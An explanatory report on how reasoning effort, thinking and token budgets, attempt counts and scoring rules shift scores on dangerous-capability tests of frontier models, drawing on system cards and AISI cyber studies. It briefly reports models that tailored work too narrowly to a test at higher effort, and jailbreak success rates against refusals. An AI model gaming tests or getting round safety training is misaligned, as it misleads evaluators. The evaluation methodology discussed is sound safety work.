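# Choosing reasoning effort, thinking budget and sampling settings for dangerous capability tests

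## The settings and the tests they affect

Dangerous capability tests measure how far an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer systems. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. Most results are given as the percentage of questions the model got right or tasks it completed. Developers publish these percentages in a model card (also called a system card), the document that accompanies a release.

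A model's score depends on the model and on how the tester ran the test. The tester must decide how hard the model should reason, how much text it may use before the run stops, how many tries it gets and how to count them. Two careful testers can make these decisions differently and publish very different scores for the same model.

### What happens between question and answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones; 1,000 tokens of English are roughly 750 words. The model produces one token at a time, and each depends on all the tokens before it. Older models began their answers immediately, but a reasoning model first works through the problem in a long chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and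 teaches the models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The chain of thought consists of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* distinguishes from the input tokens a model reads and the output tokens of its visible reply.

Researchers call the computing power a model uses at this stage inference compute or test-time compute, as opposed to the compute used to train it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures inference compute by the number of tokens generated or reasoning paths explored.

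Answering a single question takes one call to the model, but breaking into a computer takes many, so the tester runs the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and calls it in a loop. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents a common design. The model reads the task and requests an action, such as running a command on a Linux machine. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit.

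The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits long runs. Compaction gets around this limit by replacing earlier parts of the run with a summary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens in their AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

### The settings

Reasoning effort is a named level, such as low, high or max, that sets how much a model reasons and works before answering. OpenAI offers as many as seven levels, from none to max, but the available levels vary by model. If a tester doesn't choose a level, the model uses the developer's default, which is medium for GPT-6 Astra, according to AISI's *Reasoning*. At the same level, a model uses fewer tokens on an easy question than on a hard one.

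A thinking budget caps the number of reasoning tokens a model may produce in one call. McFadyen and colleagues set it at 16,000 in their main experiment, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Anthropic and Google have both deprecated this control in favor of effort, and requests that set it fail on recent Claude models.

The total token budget covers a whole attempt at a task and counts input, output and reasoning tokens. In the same main experiment, it ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, and each call also had its own, far smaller cap. Readers of model cards can easily confuse the two limits because both are given as a number of tokens. AISI, which publishes the widely used evaluation program Inspect, warns users in *Setting Limits* that the total limit does not restrict a single call.

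Testers also limit turns and time. A turn is one call to the model, however long the reply. A time limit can count all elapsed time, including waits for a busy server, or only the time the agent spends working. Inspect still scores a run that hits any of these limits, "nearly always as 'incorrect'" in AISI's words. A model that hit a limit therefore usually gets the same zero as one that could not do the task, and testers can tell the two apart only by checking the run's log.

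Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. McFadyen and colleagues used 0 for the separate model that graded written answers, since grading needs to be consistent. Evaluators are losing the ability to set temperature for the model under test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects any temperature setting, and Inspect drops the setting with a warning.

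An attempt is one independent run at a task from a fresh start. Attempts by the same model can end differently, so testers run several per task. McFadyen and colleagues ran five. Confusingly, the "attempts" option in Inspect's standard agent sets how many answers the model may submit within one run, with a default of one. Allowing several submissions usually brings in correctness feedback as well, so the model learns during the run whether its last answer was right. A real attacker sometimes gets this feedback, for example when trying a stolen password, but not always.

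The scoring rule combines the results of the attempts into a score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and testers usually estimate it by averaging the results of several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For questions with a definite answer, testers can also use consensus@k, which scores the most common of k answers. Testers choose the scoring rule separately from the number of attempts. For example, AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows a task with five repeats that Inspect reports both as a mean and as pass@5.

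Elicitation means choosing these settings, along with the prompts, the tools and sometimes further training, to bring out a model's full ability.

### One model, two scores

An invented example shows how much the settings can affect a test result. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a test system and find a hidden string, called the flag. Suppose the flag is in a protected file on a practice web server, and it usually takes about 60 turns to find a weakness, get in and reach the file. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the model and half returned by its tools.

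The model rereads the whole conversation at every call, and those tokens count toward the total token budget. At turn 50, it reads 49,000 tokens to write 500. In total, n turns use 500 × n² tokens, so 60 turns use 1.8 million.

The tester first allows 500,000 tokens per attempt, which is enough for 31 turns, and runs ten attempts. Nine stop partway through. In the tenth, the model happens to guess an administrator's password early and reaches the flag, for a score of 10%. The tester then raises the budget to 5 million tokens, enough for 100 turns, and keeps the model, effort level, prompt and tools the same. Six of ten attempts now reach the flag, for a score of 60%, and the other four follow dead ends until the budget runs out. Ten times the tokens allowed only about three times the turns, but the extra turns covered the part of the task where most of the earlier attempts had stopped.

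Other settings would also change the result. If the tester counted the exercise as solved whenever any of the ten attempts succeeded, both setups would score 100%. If the tester raised reasoning effort and the model wrote 1,500 tokens per turn instead of 500, the smaller budget would run out after 22 turns. Better reasoning on each turn might or might not make up for the lost turns.

### The kinds of test

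Biology question sets are the simplest to run, since a model can answer each question in one call. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote a set of 322 virology questions that OpenAI uses. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Virologists averaged 22.1%. Reasoning effort and the thinking budget affect scores on these tests, but a model rarely reaches a total token budget in the millions. A model trained to decline dangerous questions scores lower than its knowledge would allow, so developers sometimes test a helpful-only model, a version trained or adjusted not to refuse.

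Agentic biology tasks give the model tools and require hours of work. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them, and the score is the share of the published performance it recovers. In an OpenAI task, the model receives measurements of 5,000 variants of a viral shell and uses Python and web search to predict how well 1,100 other variants will assemble.

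Capture-the-flag exercises work as in the invented example, usually in sets of several dozen. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* contains 78 of them, drawn from a public competition and covering skills such as cryptography, forensics and web exploitation. A program checks the flag, so grading needs no judgment. AISI's private set has 71 tasks, and the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. The scoring rule varies even within AISI's work on such tasks. McFadyen and colleagues plotted mean success over five attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* uses the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts as its headline figure, which was 55% for the newest models.

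Exploit benchmarks come closer to an attacker's actual work because the model receives real software with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards partial credit for 16 intermediate abilities, pooled over five attempts. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives credit only for a complete exploit. A model that regularly gets halfway but never finishes would earn a fair score on ExploitBench and zero on ExploitGym. OpenAI limits tokens but not time when it runs ExploitGym.

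Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI describes its own as small, undefended enterprise networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 milestones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models attempted it with a budget of 100 million tokens.

### Capability thresholds

Developers run these tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. High means that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. Critical means that a model poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat,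 and the safeguards must then cover development as well. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

To inform the decision, OpenAI compares test scores with what it calls indicative thresholds. The threshold for the virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. The threshold for a set of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols is 54%, and Astra scored 41.36%. No single score determines the decision, since an internal advisory group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. But a poor choice of settings can put a score on the wrong side of its threshold, so OpenAI commits to testing with "the highest-capability tier of system settings" and treats even those results as a lower bound.

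GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI formally gave Astra the rating on September 1 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it initially limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to development until OpenAI specified safeguards fit for a Critical model. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and it published the system card on September 3.

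Part of the evidence came from very long runs. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser at the Ultra effort level, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no human guidance on the research. The first working exploit took 29 hours, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. That exploit worked against a build that turned out to lack some protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours.

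### Why the settings began to matter

Before reasoning models, testers could set a modest budget and lose little. AISI writes in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that many models plateaued quickly because they lost track of where they were, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. A bigger budget therefore mostly raised the cost of a test without improving the results. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, brought reasoning models into wide use and let testers adjust how much work a model did for each answer.

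For long cyber runs, the change came about a year later. AISI and the security company Irregular date it to November 2025, when new models began to make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* still found a plateau in every release period it examined, but the largest useful budget grew over time. A cap that was generous for one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold.

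## Setting reasoning effort and the thinking budget

A reasoning effort level such as "high" controls different things in different developers' models, and a developer can recalibrate it from one model to the next. Testers therefore need to know what each level does in the model they are testing and measure which level produces the best score.

### What the setting changes

OpenAI's effort setting guides how much the model thinks. OpenAI recommends low for quick work with tools, high for hard reasoning and complex debugging, xhigh for long jobs such as security reviews, and max only for the most complex tasks. No level corresponds to a set number of tokens. A model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

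According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting on its Claude models affects every token the model writes, including visible text and tool calls. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one and acts without explaining itself first. In a cyber test, a tool call is usually a command on a machine, so effort changes how thoroughly the agent probes its target as well as how long it thinks between commands. Anthropic warns that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, at low effort with a long agent prompt, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. An agent that stops early in a capture-the-flag exercise scores zero, even if its approach would have worked.

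Low effort leads the model to reason briefly and then answer, but a small thinking budget can cut off a long line of reasoning before it reaches a conclusion, because the budget doesn't make the model plan a shorter one. Testers who want to know what a model can do with modest compute should therefore lower the effort and leave the thinking budget high.

Recent Claude models use adaptive thinking instead of a thinking budget, so the model decides at each call whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance for that decision. The only hard limit on a call is max_tokens, which caps the combined length of the model's thinking and reply. OpenAI's equivalent is max_output_tokens. Unlike other Claude models, Claude Opus 4.5 accepts both an effort level and a thinking budget, so a tester has to set the two together.

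### Why "high" differs between models

The accepted effort levels and the defaults vary even within one company. The table combines information from Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers who use OpenAI models through Microsoft.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none |
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
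| Claude Mythos Preview | low, medium, high, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |

"High" reasoning effort is the top level on GPT-5.1 but third from the top on GPT-5.6. It is the default on Claude Opus 5 and one step above the default on Opus 5.5.

Default effort levels can easily mislead a tester who reuses old code. OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium effort. If a tester switched to GPT-5.1 without setting the effort, the model would answer without reasoning, and the test would understate its capabilities. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort lowers it by one level.

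The same effort label can mean different amounts of work even on two models from the same company. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so high effort produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 at medium effort performs about as well as the older Sonnet 4.6 at high, and Claude Fable 5 at its lower levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. A score for "high effort" is therefore incomplete without the number of tokens the model used. Both companies return the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so a tester can record it for every attempt.

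Software that connects to several developers' models may also fail to apply the reasoning settings a tester chooses. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, which documents a tool for running agents, lists the level names the tool accepts and notes that each provider supports only some of them. OpenAI rejects a request with an unsupported level, which alerts the tester. With other providers, the tool may convert the level to a different one or ignore it. The tool also passes thinking budgets to only some providers, and xAI and Mistral currently ignore them. A tester could therefore set every model to the same level and unknowingly run several of them at their defaults. The reasoning-token counts would usually reveal the mistake, because a model that ignored the setting would use about as many tokens at low as at max.

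### Effort over a long run

In a cyber test, an agent may call the model hundreds of times, and the amount of reasoning varies between calls even at a fixed effort level. Claude usually does most of its reasoning at the first call after new instructions. It can skip thinking at later calls that only process tool output, even at max effort. Anthropic also finds that thinking per call tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer. This could matter in an attack on a network, where the hardest decision may come after many turns of exploration. A tester can check for this decrease by plotting reasoning tokens per call against the turn number.

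If the model reasons too little in the later part of a run, the tester can change the prompt as well as the effort level. Anthropic suggests including a request to think hard in individual messages, for example at planning steps, and notes that the exact wording can affect the result. Some Claude models also let the tester change the effort level partway through a conversation. Either method changes the elicitation, so the tester has to apply it to every model in the comparison.

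A model's earlier reasoning may also disappear between calls. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 kept the messages from earlier turns but dropped the reasoning behind them. GPT-5.6 keeps that reasoning by default, so it can build on a plan instead of reconstructing it. Testers can choose either behavior on supported models, and each response shows which one applied. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) states in a footnote that all models took ExploitBench with "reasoning continuity". Without it, a model at high effort could use many of its tokens repeating earlier reasoning.

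### Modes that run several agents

Some products use more computing on a request than the effort setting alone allows, for example by sampling several lines of reasoning in parallel or dividing the work among several agents. Google's Gemini Deep Think is one such mode. The user sees what looks like a single answer from a single model, but a test of the ordinary model may underestimate what the product can do.

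OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, a ChatGPT setting that ran the company's main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with parallel computing. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in this setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". That assumption is reasonable for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, since both versions have the same training. It is harder to defend for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the parallel setting is meant to get better answers from the same model.

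OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later reported results for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on two biology design tasks. On the first, designing DNA sequences, Pro beat a freely available design method 16.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. On the second, picking out the one protein that binds to a target, Pro scored 0.0% and the ordinary version 0.4%. Both versions were far below the respective thresholds of 90% and 30%, so the choice of version did not affect the safety decision.

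In the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families, testers set pro mode separately from reasoning effort. If a tester selects pro on GPT-5.6 without specifying an effort level, the model runs at medium. A result labeled "pro" could therefore come from a model running well below its maximum effort.

xAI tested its multi-agent mode for safety but reported dangerous capabilities only for a single agent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives refusal results for both modes. Under attempts by users to bypass the model's safety training, the single agent gave a prohibited answer 1% of the time and the multi-agent version 2%. The biology, chemistry and cyber results are for the single agent alone. It solved 53% of the hacking challenges in CyBench, a public capture-the-flag set, and xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The multi-agent mode might have scored no higher,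 but users could choose it, and the published results leave open how much it adds. The modes did differ on another measure. When xAI asked for confidence estimates on a set of expert-level academic questions, the multi-agent version's estimates were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.26 against 0.19.

OpenAI's Ultra is the clearest case of a multi-agent mode that a developer included in its dangerous capability tests. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5.6 as a mode that uses subordinate agents to speed up complex work. The GPT-6 Astra system card calls Ultra a reasoning effort, but the highest effort level in OpenAI's API is max. A tester who chooses the top level in the API is therefore still testing a single agent.

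### Cyber results at different effort levels

Until recently, model cards usually gave one score per test. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began showing a curve of scores across effort levels, so readers can see how much effort a model needed to reach a given score. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-5.6 models improved strongly on ExploitGym as reasoning increased. A single score at medium effort would have understated what these models could do.

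By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested, so the choice of level could not have hidden any ability that this benchmark measures. The result is little evidence of whether effort matters for Astra in general, since a model can't score above 100%. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because the benchmark uses older flaws that Astra may have seen in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in.

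OpenAI made a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens, so its advantage did not come from longer reasoning.

A test like ExploitGym can show more about how reasoning effort affects Astra's hacking ability than one the model has already mastered, because it leaves more room for the score to change. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI found that Astra also used tokens more efficiently than Sol on this test, especially in shorter solutions.

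OpenAI used Ultra for its hardest tests, including the 41-hour browser attack described earlier. It ran Astra in Codex, its coding agent, with web access, and provided a goal, the target's source code and builds, and common research tools such as debuggers. Human experts only monitored the runs for safety and checked the results. In a separate test on an operating system kernel, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and turned one into a working attack within 12 hours.

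These runs show what Astra can do at a very high setting, but OpenAI did not publish the same tests at lower effort or with a single agent, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the subordinate agents contributed. The security company Irregular tested Astra separately in closed environments without internet access. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's most difficult category. The targets and tools also differed from OpenAI's, so Ultra may explain only part of the difference in results.

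An earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that more agents can't make up for every weakness. OpenAI gave Sol a scaffold that could pursue many lines of research in parallel for days while people supervised and redirected the work. Sol found promising flaws in hardened software but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judgment about which leads deserved more work, rather than the breadth of the search. More parallel agents would have widened the search but might not have improved that judgment.

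### Claude Mythos Preview

The cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview apparently used lower settings. Anthropic (2026) described the model in its April system card as its most capable to date. An unofficial summary of the card's cyber chapter, *Section 3*, lists the test settings as no thinking and default effort, which on this model is high. In tests with several turns, Claude also had a "think" tool for writing out its reasoning between actions, so it could still reason in those tests despite the "no thinking" setting. The summary does not give a reason for the choice.

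The effect of these settings probably varied between tests. Mythos Preview solved every challenge in the 35-task subset of CyBench that Anthropic used, so higher effort could not have improved that score. It scored 83% on CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. In another test, it had to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. It took full control in 72.4% of attempts, but nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the figure fell to 4.4%. The model might have found more ways in with max effort or full thinking, so a second run would be most useful for the 4.4% result.

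Testers can't repeat this no-thinking setup on some newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 always use adaptive thinking, and Opus 5.5 returns an error if a tester tries to turn it off. Comparing one of these models with Mythos Preview without thinking would mix the improvement in the model with the effect of the changed setting. To separate the two, the tester would have to rerun Mythos Preview with thinking on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Readers need to know both models' effort levels to judge how much of a gap like this comes from the model.

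### When more reasoning lowers the score

In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's card, OpenAI explains that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users receive, and capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Testing at maximum effort gives an upper bound as long as scores rise with effort. When more reasoning produces worse results, researchers call the pattern inverse scaling.

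The clearest examples of higher effort hurting performance come from outside cyber and biology. In PostTrainBench Lite, a test of AI research skills, a model has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. OpenAI found that at higher effort, both current and earlier models sometimes tailored their work too narrowly to the test and did worse. Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) originally gave the best level as max, but Anthropic corrected this two days after publication. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 warns that max can cause overthinking on some simpler tasks and on tasks that require a fixed output format.

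These examples show that max effort is not automatically the upper bound, though they don't establish that more effort reduces hacking ability. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 already gets most of the gain at high effort and that further gains vary by task. It recommends max for measuring the model's ceiling, but often expects only a small improvement over xhigh.

A score can also fall at higher effort if the tester set another limit too low. An agent that thinks longer at each turn reaches a fixed total token budget after fewer turns, as in the invented web server example. Time limits have a similar effect. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym with limits of two and six hours, using an internal service that generated text faster than the public one. When OpenAI converted the times to public speeds, some successful runs would have exceeded the limits. An outside tester with the same limits and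 slower access could therefore get lower scores, particularly at high effort.

The cap on a single call can create the most misleading result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at both high and max effort, with the same cap. At high, it gets 60 right and hits the cap on 2. At max, it gets 55 right and hits the cap on 15. Max looks worse, but the model never finished those 15 answers. Leaving them out would give 55 of 85, or 65%, which is also unreliable because the unfinished questions are probably harder than average. The tester has to raise the cap and rerun those questions. If the model then gets 8 of the 15 right, its score at max is 63%, and the apparent inverse scaling disappears.

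### Finding the best level

The most reliable way to choose an effort level is to run part of the test at every level, which is called an effort sweep. Anthropic recommends a new sweep for each model instead of carrying over old settings. The prompt, tools and scaffold should stay the same throughout. The total token budget and any time limit should be large enough for runs at the higher levels to finish.

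The subset should contain tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, since tasks with the same result every time can't be used to measure the effect of effort. It should also include a few tasks that no earlier model has solved, because extra reasoning may matter most on those. With 20 tasks and five attempts per task at each of five effort levels, the sweep takes 500 runs. If the tester can use a pro or multi-agent mode, the sweep should include it as a separate setting, with its effort level specified.

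Before comparing scores, the tester should count how many responses hit the token cap at each level. OpenAI marks these responses "incomplete" and gives max_output_tokens as the reason, while Anthropic gives max_tokens as the stop reason. The model can use the whole cap on reasoning and return no visible answer, which an automatic grader may mark wrong. In an agentic test, the call may end before the model has written its next command.

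OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for several Opus models at xhigh or max effort, and recommends 128,000, the maximum, for Sonnet 5.5 on coding tasks with tools. The 16,000-token thinking budget in the AISI study of inference compute would be too small for some of the problems OpenAI describes. When responses hit the cap, Anthropic tells ordinary users to raise the cap or lower the effort. In a capability test, the tester should raise the cap, because lowering the effort could remove the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

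Small differences between levels may be due to chance. With 100 runs per level and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each score and about 7 for the difference between two scores, assuming the runs are independent. Using the same tasks at every level reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, but a gap of 3 or 4 points is still weak evidence that one level is better.

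Picking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upward. If all five levels were equally good, the highest score would still be about 6 points above the model's true success rate, on average. The tester should therefore use the sweep only to choose the level, and take the score from fresh attempts on the full test. If two levels score too closely to separate, running the full test at both is safer than choosing the one that costs less to run.

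The best effort level may differ between tests, so each test needs its own sweep. A model could do best at max effort on a set of difficult exploits and at high effort on short biology questions. The tester should keep the best level for each test and record it with the score, the cap, the number of reasoning tokens used and the share of responses cut off.

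## Setting the total token budget for cyber tests

In a cyber test, the total token budget largely determines how many steps an agent can try before the attempt ends. AISI used to allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a capture-the-flag task. By the time it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026, it allowed 50 million on the harder tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges. Several 2026 experiments measured how much increases of this size change the results.

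### What ends an attempt

A tester can limit an attempt by tokens, turns, time or money, and often sets more than one limit. The attempt ends when the agent reaches any one of them, so a large token budget makes no difference if the agent runs out of turns first.

One kind of limit, such as turns, does not convert into another, such as tokens, at a fixed rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that agents had used about 473,000 tokens after 50 turns and about 16 million after 250. Five times the turns took about 34 times the tokens, mainly because the agent rereads a longer conversation at every turn.

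Token limits are usually easier to compare between tests than time or spending limits. Time limits favor models that run on fast servers. A spending limit buys more work whenever prices fall, so a score from a $10 attempt this year may not be comparable with one from last year. Token limits avoid both problems, although models from different developers divide text into tokens somewhat differently. For a capability test, it makes sense to set the time and spending limits high enough that the total token budget always runs out first.

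Time limits on single actions can also lower scores. In their non-cyber tests that gave models a computer, McFadyen and colleagues stopped any command that ran for more than 180 seconds and returned an error to the model. The same rule in a cyber test could stop a network scan or an attempt to crack a password. They also stopped any call to the model after 90 minutes, but reran every attempt in which this happened, so that limit did not lower any scores.

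### Running past the context window

Without compaction, an attempt has to stop when the conversation fills the model's context window, even if much of the token budget is left. In the invented web server example, where each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a model with a 200,000-token window would have to stop after 200 turns, having used only 20 million of its 50 million budgeted tokens.

Now suppose the scaffold compacts the conversation at 130,000 tokens, the trigger that McFadyen and colleagues used, and the summary is 10,000 tokens long. The agent reaches the first compaction after 130 turns and about 8.5 million tokens. It then continues from the summary and reaches the next compaction after another 120 turns and about 8.5 million more tokens. At this rate, the 50-million-token budget allows about 700 turns instead of 200.

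Compaction can hurt performance because a summary can leave out something the agent needs later. The agent might lose a password it found early on, or retry an approach that had already failed. The score therefore depends partly on how well the model summarizes its own work. If success rates stop rising soon after the first compaction, the tester should read some of the summaries before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

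### Raising the cap on capture-the-flag tasks

In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular tested whether the usual cyber budgets had become too small. Each organization ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction.

One set of runs at the highest budget is enough to calculate the score at any smaller one. The tester records how many tokens the agent had used when each attempt succeeded, and the score at a given budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within it. Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 2 million, 7 million and 22 million tokens. The score is 20% at a budget of 2.5 million, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. This works as long as the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that expected to stop at 2.5 million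 tokens might plan differently.

Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks, which would be about six in a set of 71. These included some of the harder tasks, so they matter for a capability threshold even though there were few of them.

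AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each further gain therefore takes more tokens than the last. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens adds 2.5 million per attempt, while raising it from 50 million to 100 million adds 50 million for roughly the same improvement. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

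The larger budgets were still affordable. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Irregular paid less than $1 on average for its easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

AISI acknowledges that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. It also could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. But the older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain why the newer ones gained more.

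### Longer attacks on simulated networks

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that larger token budgets helped agents on cyber ranges, where each step depends on earlier ones and an agent could have used the extra tokens only to get more lost. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, The Last Ones (the 32-step attack on a company network) and Cooling Tower (a seven-step attack on an industrial control system).

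Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain and only had to let the agent run longer.

The 59% appears to be a relative increase. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6 steps, and AISI later reported an average of 16 for the same model with up to 100 million tokens. Going from 9.8 to 15.6 steps is a gain of about 18 percentage points in the share of the attack completed.

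Over this period, better models improved results more than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best attempt reached three.

Counting steps can overstate how close a model came to finishing. The best attempt on The Last Ones completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

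For some models, the results at high budgets also come from fewer attempts. In the April results, AISI had 15 attempts each for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex at up to 10 million tokens, but only five attempts per model continued to 100 million. A change in these models' curves just after 10 million tokens could therefore come from the smaller sample. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview each had ten attempts over the full range.

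Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to AISI's July post on test-time compute, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would have had a completion rate of zero, and evaluators could have compared them only by the number of steps they finished.

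### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

In a study published in June, McFadyen and colleagues examined whether larger budgets help as much outside cybersecurity. The study covered seven benchmarks and a total of 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026.

The main experiment ran six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five non-cyber benchmarks with the same scaffold. The Claude models ran at xhigh effort and the GPT models at high. The researchers set the thinking budget at 16,000 tokens per call because scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, reportedly peak at that budget.

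Each model made five attempts per task with correctness feedback and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts across all models and 398 tasks. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's earlier data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones. These tests also allowed five attempts per task and used a very similar setup with correctness feedback. Because AISI did not collect this data for the main experiment, small differences between the cyber results and the others may come from the setup.

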